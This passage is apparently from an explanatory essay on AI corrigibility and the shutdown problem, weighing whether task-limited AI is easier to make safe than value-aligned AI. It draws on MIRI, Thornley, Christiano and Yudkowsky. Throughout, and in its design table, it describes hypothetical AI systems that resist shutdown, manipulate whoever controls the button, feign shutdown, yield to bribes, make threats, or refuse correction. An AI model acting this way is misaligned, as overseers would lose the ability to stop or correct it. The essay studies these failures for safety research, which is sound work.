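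Harms also became less confident about the attractor basin. Two agents may behave almost equally well but have very different designs, so removing the last fault might require building a new agent rather than adjusting the old one. Testing may also fail to reveal the fault. Harms compares this to a car engine that stops making a strange noise after a repair. A mechanic can drive the car to check the repair, but releasing a powerful AI to check it could do permanent harm. Harms still considers corrigibility a better target than human values as a whole, though he would prefer that nobody build such an AI until the theory improves.

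### How much a failed search proves

MIRI's confidence that alignment is difficult rests partly on this history. Its researchers argue that if there were a natural way for AIs to let people fix mistakes, a simple version would probably show up in toy models. How much the failure to find one proves depends on how thoroughly people have looked. Suppose somebody initially gives a simple solution a 50 per cent chance of existing. If the search had a 90 per cent chance of missing it, the failure lowers that probability only to about 47 per cent. If the search had a 20 per cent chance of missing it, the probability falls to about 17 per cent.

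Little work has gone into the search. MIRI writes that the problem has received nothing close to the effort spent on string theory. Harms's formula stood for 17 months with an error that no reader reported, and he knows of no other MIRI researcher who examined it seriously. One commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* says that supporting the book's claim would take something like 20 papers, each weakening the assumptions and mapping the ways around any impossibility result. Some of that work now exists, including Thornley's theorems, but much of it is recent and comes from a few people.

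The attempts have also not been independent of each other. Another commenter thought of a solution within minutes of reading MIRI's account, then learned that it closely resembled Armstrong's indifference method with a known correction. In the commenter's example, Bob earns £1 for each minute left before midnight when he reaches Tower Bridge. If Alice presses a button, he must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay changes to cover the difference in travel time from wherever he is. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives an extra £10.

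Bob has no reason to influence the button, and the commenter considers the narrow problem of switching goals solved. But Bob will not add even a second to his journey to stay close to both places. MIRI also wanted an agent that would build the button into its robots, which requires the kind of preparation Bob refuses to make. If many people arrive at indifference and stop there, their failures provide little more evidence than a single failure would.

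MIRI's puzzle also described the agent by its utility functions. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that the behaviour people want from an agent with a shutdown button implies incomplete preferences. If so, the requirements conflict for the kind of agent the workshops considered, but this is much weaker evidence about agents with incomplete preferences. Several commenters on MIRI's account say that expected utility theory describes people, companies and language models poorly. Others defend it as the best theory available, and one argues that building a useful agent without it would probably be harder.

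The broader list of traits may contain conflicts of its own. Soares and colleagues want an agent to assist when its programmers change it, and also to preserve people's ability to shut it down. An agent ordered to remove its off switch cannot do both. A general definition would have to specify which requirement matters more, and whether that changes if the programmers are making a mistake.

### Impossible, undefined or unbuilt

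Nobody has proved that corrigibility is impossible, and a general proof would require defining the term first. The existing theorems concern narrower properties, such as leaving a shutdown button alone.

Developers may be able to build corrigible systems without an agreed definition, just as they train language models to follow instructions without a theory of obedience, but they would find it harder to know how far to trust the result. Gunter and colleagues partly address this by asking whether an agent known to shut down in one setting will still do so in a slightly different one. Suppose every policy within some distance of the best possible score shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within half that distance will shut down in fewer than N + 1 steps, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but which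 it can leave.

This result assumes that developers know what the agent is trying to achieve, and the agent may still resist for a while before it shuts down. For systems such as language models, Gunter and colleagues also prove a limit on how quickly the chance of shutdown can fall when inputs change slightly. Neither result covers the change from a weak AI to a much stronger one, which is the case that worries MIRI.

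A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* roughly estimates what that change might require. The commenter assumes that each time the length of the tasks an AI can complete doubles, the effort needed to keep it corrigible also doubles, while total training effort grows by half. These growth rates are guesses. After ten doublings, corrigibility would take up (2/1.5)¹⁰, or about 18 times, its present share of the effort. If that share is now 0.2 per cent, it would rise to just under 4 per cent, but a present share of 6 per cent would exceed the whole budget. The commenter also expects developers to have less commercial reason to keep AIs corrigible once people no longer understand what the AIs are doing.

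## Whether task-limited AI is as hard as value loading

Corrigibility has no agreed definition, so people who want a task-limited AI have to choose among partial designs. The table lists the condition each design drops. Some of these conditions come from the theorems, and others are ordinary features of an expected utility maximiser.

| Design | Condition it drops | Benefit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
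| Utility indifference | Option Set Independence | No reason to sacrifice work to prevent a press | Neglects shutdown in machines it builds; presses the button on bad news |
| Causal indifference | Weighing outcomes by the real chance of a press | Prepares for shutdown | May manipulate the person who decides |
| Holtman's safety layer | Weighing outcomes by the real chance of a press | Maintains the equipment it needs for shutdown | Gives in to a large enough bribe |
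| Carey and Everitt's constraints | Freedom to choose any policy | Human never does worse than under shutdown | Needs the human's true utility function |
| Corrigibility transformation | Counting the effects of updates it accepts | Accepts changes of goal as well as shutdown | Plans as if no update will take effect |
| Assistance game | Certainty about its goal | Wants people to decide | Stops deferring once it is confident, even if it is wrong |
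| Trained aversion | Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Avoids manipulation directly | Nobody can tell how general or strong the aversion is |
| POST-agency | Completeness | Gives nothing up to change how long it runs | Loses performance; can be reckless |
| Strict ranking | The Archimedean property | No amount of work outweighs obedience | A tiny risk to obedience can outweigh the whole task |
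| Shutdown-seeking AI | The ban on causing shutdown | Dangerous abilities trigger shutdown | Has a reason to make threats |
| Short horizon | Patience | Makes only small sacrifices to control the button | Does poorly at work with many steps |
| Quantilisation | Maximisation | Resists rarely | Still has a reason to resist |
| Low impact | Caring only about the task | Resistance counts against it | The wrong baseline reverses the effect |
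| CAST | Every goal except staying correctable | One goal covers all the traits | Lacks a sound formal measure |

Most of these designs make the agent disregard information that a competent agent would normally use, which causes problems wherever that information would have been useful. The indifferent agent doesn't prepare for shutdown because it disregards the chance that the shutdown button will be pressed. The neutral agent disregards how its actions affect how long it runs, so it doesn't avoid actions that will get it stopped.

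The designs differ mainly in how much the agent must know about people. A designer can give up Completeness or shorten the agent's horizon without describing anything people value. This may keep the off switch working, but it does nothing to make the agent's work harmless. The assistance game and Carey and Everitt's constraints also address harm, and both need a good account of what the human wants.

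Whether task-limited AI is as hard as value loading therefore depends partly on what "as hard" means. It could mean any of three things:

1. Nobody can solve one problem without solving the other.
2. Both take about as much to specify.
3. It is equally hard to verify that a solution works.

### Whether solving one solves the other

In one sense, value loading would be enough, because an agent that always did what people wanted would also shut down when they wanted it to. Thornley mentions two complications. The first is that people don't all want the same thing. If one owner of a factory wants to stop a robot and the other wants it to continue, an instruction to do what people want doesn't determine what the robot should do. The second is that people may change their minds. Suppose the residents of a town want a marsh drained when they build an agent, but later value the marsh. An agent that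 follows their current wishes will stop draining it, but one that has learned to want the marsh drained will carry on and has a reason to resist correction. Thornley considers this a reason to want a shutdown button even for an agent that starts out aligned, because people could then replace it with one that serves their new wishes.

An AI that serves what is good, rather than what people currently want, is a clearer exception. Yudkowsky's example of a sovereign follows something like coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This AI might conclude that people would later regret switching it off, and refuse to stop. If its values are right, refusing may be for the best. But the AI would still not solve the shutdown problem, which requires it to obey the button whether or not pressing it is wise. People also couldn't easily tell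 a justified refusal from one by an AI with the wrong values.

None of the theorems implies that solving the shutdown problem requires value loading. Thornley's conditions concern the structure of an agent's preferences, and the neutral coffee robot left its switch alone without knowing anything about its owner's values. Carey and Everitt's guarantee does depend on those values, but it covers more than shutdown. People who only need an AI to stop when told can, in principle, treat the two problems separately.

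*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, a 2024 post, tries to separate task-limited AI from value loading by making obedience the AI's central goal. The AI would learn what people mean by their instructions, so its builders would not have to solve ethics first. A command to stop would be one more instruction to follow. The post compares the AI to a good employee who is told to open a European division. The employee would not spend the whole budget on it without consulting the boss, because that would limit the employee's ability to carry out later orders.

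However, if the AI cares about carrying out later orders, the shutdown problem returns, because it cannot carry them out once it is off. The author acknowledges this conflict and warns that an AI that took its goal to extremes might kill its user after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt it. The theorems can apply to obedience just as they do to other goals.

Christiano proposes that the AI act on its overseer's short-term preferences, including any preference about whether it stays on. In a 2017 essay also called *Corrigibility*, he writes that such an AI turns off because its overseer wants it to. It doesn't need new evidence or carefully balanced incentives to do so. This is a limited form of value loading, since the AI learns what its overseer wants now but doesn't need a complete account of the overseer's long-term values.

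### How much each takes to specify

In the discussion under Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how much specification is needed. Yudkowsky compared the sovereign, which follows extrapolated volition and decides for itself what is good in the long term, with an AI that takes short-term objectives from people and pursues them cautiously, with little unnecessary impact. The cautious AI describes its plans and their likely consequences so that people can check them before it acts. He thought it very plausible that this AI would be much easier to build safely, because it avoids many of the problems he considers dangerous and philosophically difficult.

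Yudkowsky's example is an AI that makes a burrito. A cautious AI could do this without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society, or whether making the burrito was the right thing to do. It would try to avoid needless effects and would tell its user about any large ones it expected. It would sometimes be more careful than necessary, because some of these effects would turn out not to matter. Yudkowsky expected this kind of caution to be "a LOT easier" to specify than everything people value, though still not easy.

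Christiano doubted that anyone could write such a rule without relying on predictions about the user, writing, "I don't see much hope for that." He thought an AI that avoids harm has to predict what the user would call harm, or which precautions the user would recommend. Some designs for task-limited AI need a rule that works without these predictions. Arbital, for example, lists "behaviorist genies", which would understand the material world very well but model human minds only in limited ways or not at all. If Christiano is right, such a genie would have trouble recognising harm.

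#### Replacing orders with predictions

Christiano also argued that an AI able to predict its user this well would seldom need real orders. He described a "pseudo-genie" that consults a person only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the person would say and acts on the prediction. If the original genie is safe, the pseudo-genie should be safe too, unless it predicts badly. He thought insisting on real orders added little safety and would soon become impractical, since people would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision.

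Yudkowsky accepted much of this for an AI that predicts people accurately, but he doubted that the AIs people ought to build would predict them accurately at the most critical moments. In one of his examples, a person giving 100 rounds of orders would say something important in at least one of them. The best prediction for any single round is that the person will not say it, but leaving it out of all 100 rounds would be catastrophic.

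A pseudo-genie could miss an order to stop in this way. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in each round that the person would give one. A pseudo-genie that always acts on the most likely prediction is right 99 per cent of the time and never stops. Over 100 rounds, there is about a 63 per cent chance that a real person would have given the order at least once. Christiano had suggested training a system to flag any instruction with a 1 per cent chance of provoking a vigorous objection. That would catch the problem, but it would flag every round, so the AI would still have to consult the person each time.

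In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a person can look into ten barrels and an AI cannot. The person reports that each of the first nine contains red balls, and the AI predicts that the tenth does too. The tenth contains white balls, and the person is astonished that anyone could confuse white with red, though the AI's prediction was reasonable given its evidence. Yudkowsky argues that people's reaction to a new case may depend on a value that earlier cases never revealed, which is why he would keep people involved.

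Christiano replied that such errors need not be catastrophic. An AI that misunderstood its user might do things the user didn't quite want, but he saw no reason why it would start pursuing an alien goal. For example, it would be very unlikely to predict that the user would give an instruction that would lead to the user's death, since it doesn't need a detailed understanding of human values to know that the user wants to live.

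Their disagreement is therefore largely about how hard it is to predict people. Christiano narrows the gap in difficulty mostly by making the alternative to a task-limited AI look easier, so his argument gives little support to anyone who thinks both projects are hopeless. Yudkowsky also allowed that the gap might be small for a different reason. If nearly all the difficulty lies in keeping an AI's goals stable or getting it to do anything its builders specify, moving from the cautious AI to the sovereign would add only 1 per cent.

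### Values inside the safety concepts

Christiano's doubt about harm applies to other words that designers use to restrict AI. Arbital's *Value-laden* calls a category value-laden if an agent couldn't reliably apply it without a lot of complicated information about what people want. The entry gives the example of an AI that has to cure cancer without important side effects. A 5 per cent rise in the patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone would probably not matter much, but most people would consider a 5 per cent rise in serotonin important if it significantly changed the patient's emotional state. The AI could learn from biology what each change does to the body, but not which change people mind.

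*Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* makes a similar objection to formal measures of impact. It begins with scientists who announce a low-impact AI with four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, red or blue light, but the scientists can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war.

Starting a war is not a low-impact action, but a utility function with an enormous penalty for a yellow light in a particular room would rate the war as having less impact than the light. That utility function is absurd, yet a measure that treats all utility functions alike has no basis for excluding it. The author raises the same problem with tests that reward an agent for not breaking vases. Every action changes the world irreversibly, and researchers count the vases but ignore the convection currents in the room because people care about vases.

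Arbital's entry suggests that an AI could instead try to minimise all side effects and check the remaining ones with its user, without first deciding which are important. "Any impact" may be simpler to describe than "impact people care about", just as a library of every possible book takes less information to describe than a library with one particular book. The resulting mistakes would mostly be harmless, since the AI might ask about the thyroid hormone but would also ask about serotonin.

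This helps less with the other concepts that a task-limited AI needs. The broadest definition of manipulation would include any influence on whether people press the button, even the influence an agent has by reporting its progress honestly or doing its job well. If designers banned all influence, they would get an agent that was useless or withheld information from its users. They would have to separate acceptable influence from manipulation, and Thornley sees no simple formula for this.

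A broad definition of safe shutdown causes a different problem, because stopping everything immediately can also do harm. Somebody has to decide which consequences are acceptable. The AI can't always ask people, because the order to stop may come when there is no time for questions or when they no longer trust its description of the situation.

#### Less to specify, but perhaps the hardest part

Even so, *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* describes defining low impact or corrigibility as "strictly easier" than writing a utility function for everything people value. People with very different moral and political views would agree that a cautious AI shouldn't needlessly smash vases and can ignore convection currents, so one definition could suit many different sets of values. But the author has often tried and failed to produce such a definition, and thinks producing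 one is much harder than the rest of the work on these concepts.

An example with invented numbers shows how both claims could be true. Suppose that specifying everything people value means answering 1,000 separate questions, that a limited task raises only 50 of them, and that one wrong answer is enough to cause serious harm.

| Specification | Questions | Chance of answering each correctly | Chance of answering all correctly |
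|---|---|---|---|
| Everything people value | 1,000 | 99.9% | 36.8% |
| Limited task | 50 | 99.9% | 95.1% |
| Limited task with harder questions | 50 | 99% | 60.5% |

The limited task has the better chance in both cases, but it loses more than half of its advantage if its 50 questions are harder than average.

A commenter on the post doubts that designers need to answer such questions formally. The commenter argues that programmers get decent results on the cases that actually arise, even for problems with no solution that works in every conceivable case. An AI that divides up the world sensibly would probably not treat a yellow light as worse than a war, and a formal definition is necessary only for extreme confidence, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. The author replies that designers still have to define, at least to some extent, what counts as a reasonable utility function.

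Designers probably have to specify much less for a task-limited AI than for a sovereign, because they can leave out whatever has no bearing on the task. But they still have to include the human values that distinguish informing people from manipulating them, and a safe stop from a dangerous one.

### What people would have to verify

People can tolerate mistakes in a specification if they can find and correct them after the AI has started work. Whether they can do this depends on which part of the design is wrong.

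| Part with the mistake | Likely result | Can people still stop the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The values of a sovereign | It pursues the wrong goals indefinitely | Only if its builders also solved the shutdown problem |
| The task description, with a sound shutdown design | It does damage until somebody notices | Yes |
| The shutdown design of a task-limited AI | It may resist while it still has something to gain | Perhaps not |
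| The way an assistance-game robot learns | It becomes confident about the wrong goal | Not if it expects to learn the rest without people |

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives an example of the last kind, an AI that thought people wanted only office supplies. Its builders made it uncertain, but they still had to get its method of learning right before they switched it on.

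With a working off switch, the builders of a task-limited AI have less to get right on the first attempt. Suppose a sovereign's values and a task's description each have a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake, and a task-limited AI's off switch has a 1 per cent chance of failing when people need it. The sovereign then has a 10 per cent chance of making a serious mistake that nobody can stop. For a single job by the task-limited AI, the chance is 0.1 per cent if the two faults are independent.

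This hundredfold advantage doesn't last if people use the AI repeatedly and learn nothing from its mistakes. Over 100 jobs, the chance of at least one serious mistake that nobody can stop rises to about 9.5 per cent, almost as high as for the sovereign. In practice, people could correct the task description whenever the off switch worked. But the faults may not be independent, because the same flaw in training could give the AI both the wrong goal and a reason to resist correction.

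Christiano's 2017 essay explains why a mistake in building an AI might be easier to survive if the AI accepts correction. If an AI accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in those values could make them adversaries. An AI that follows the overseer's preferences about correction has a reason to fix such differences. Even if it understands those preferences only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would want it to understand them better. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep doesn't matter, instead of balancing on a beam.

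He also argues that an AI doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button. This seems right, and it suggests that this preference is one of the easier ones to learn. But the AI also has to act on that prediction when its task gives it a reason not to. Christiano grants that learned corrigibility is vulnerable to failures of robustness, so it doesn't adequately protect against them. Harms hoped for a similar self-correcting effect but has since become less confident about it.

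Testing whether an AI has learned a value-laden category may not reveal the cases it gets wrong. Arbital's entry describes programmers who teach an AI which things count as people, using training examples that include rocks, shoes, cats and several humans, but not a cryonically suspended brain. By many natural measures, the brain is more similar to a rock than to a living person, so the AI might pass every test and still harm it. A construction AI could likewise learn to respond to spoken orders and a red button, but ignore a worker who runs towards a crane waving both arms.

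A limited task could make such gaps rarer. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that an AI's motivations don't have to be fully human-like, as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. An AI that paints cars should meet fewer kinds of input than one that runs an economy, so developers could test a larger share of them. The advantage is smaller if the AI has broad abilities, since it may discover ways of resisting that have nothing to do with cars.

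A small task therefore makes it no easier to verify that an AI has learned a given value-laden concept. But it does reduce the number of concepts that matter and the range of situations in which they have to work, and it may leave people able to fix their mistakes.

### Shutdown for a sovereign under development

To develop a sovereign by trial and error, its builders would need it to accept shutdown and changes to its goals, just as a task-limited AI should. A finished sovereign with the right values should not need an off switch, but its builders would probably make mistakes along the way. They would then face the agent that Soares and colleagues imagined in 2015, which has the wrong goals and a reason to stop anyone from correcting them.

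The builders of a sovereign need the shutdown guarantee only until they finish their work, while the users of a task-limited AI need it for as long as they use the AI. Shutdown may also be simpler during development if the AI runs on an isolated computer.

In other ways, a sovereign needs a stronger guarantee. If it improves itself as far as it can, its abilities may exceed those its builders have tested. The builders also have to decide when its values are good enough to let it act without further correction, and if they decide too early, they may not be able to correct it later.

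The builders of a sovereign have to solve much of the shutdown problem as well as value loading, unless they can get its values right without ever running a faulty version. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer a sovereign. How much difficulty a limited task avoids depends on how much of the sovereign's difficulty the two projects share. If they share 20 per cent, a limited task could avoid up to 80 per cent. If they share 99 per cent, as Yudkowsky thought possible, it could avoid only 1 per cent. Nobody has measured this share, and the theorems provide no way to measure it.

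Yudkowsky recommends that researchers first list the problems of building a sovereign, then check which become easier for a task-limited AI. He worries that people who start with the limited task will overlook some of them. Shutdown is one problem that mostly remains for a task-limited AI.

### Whether the theorems describe real agents

The theorems describe idealised agents with orderly preferences and definite beliefs, though the comparison so far has used them as a guide to how capable AIs will behave. Thorstad accepts conditions such as Backward Induction, Transitivity and Option Set Independence for the sake of argument, but notes that some philosophers and economists reject them even as requirements of rational choice. If rational choice does not require one of these conditions, a capable AI might violate it.

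Thorstad also criticises the informal argument from instrumental convergence because it treats goals one at a time. An AI may have many goals, and survival could help with some and conflict with others. Suppose a robot gains 10 from delivering its remaining parcels but loses 15 if it defies its user. It will shut down when told to, even though staying on would help with the parcels. Predicting whether an AI will resist shutdown therefore requires knowing which goals it has and how it weighs them. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an AI might have. He considers the evidence from language models too limited to make up for the weaknesses in the argument.

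The point about multiple goals is weaker for a task-limited AI. Its designers deliberately leave out most human concerns, and those concerns might have given it a reason to stop. If training works as they intend, the AI will be closer to the single-minded agent in the standard argument than an AI with a broad mix of human concerns would be.

#### Whether capable agents will come to fit the conditions

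Defenders of the theorems can reply that agents may come closer to the ideal as they become more capable. Omohundro's argument about wasted resources gives one reason to expect this. But that argument is much weaker against preferential gaps than against circular preferences, and Thornley's Second and Third Theorems require Completeness, which rules out such gaps.

Thornley gives a more practical reason. Developers want useful agents, and training them to be useful would tend to make them foresighted and somewhat patient, whichever theory of rational choice is correct.

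Thornley's argument also does not need machines to have beliefs and desires in the human sense. It is enough for an agent to act as if it had them, as MuZero acts as if it knows that rooks are worth more than knights.

This reply works better for some conditions than for others. Useful agents will almost certainly plan ahead and prefer better chances of getting what they want. It is much less clear that they need complete preferences, and Thornley's own proposal depends on their being useful without them. The theorems also don't cover agents that meet the conditions only approximately. Such an agent might leave its shutdown button alone in most situations but resist shutdown in a few important ones.

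Someone who doubts the theorems has more reason to think that a task-limited AI is easier to build safely than one that depends on value loading. If real agents turn out to be less single-minded than the theorems assume, the shutdown problem may be easier than it appears. Value loading would still be hard, mainly because people care about so many things and describe them so poorly.
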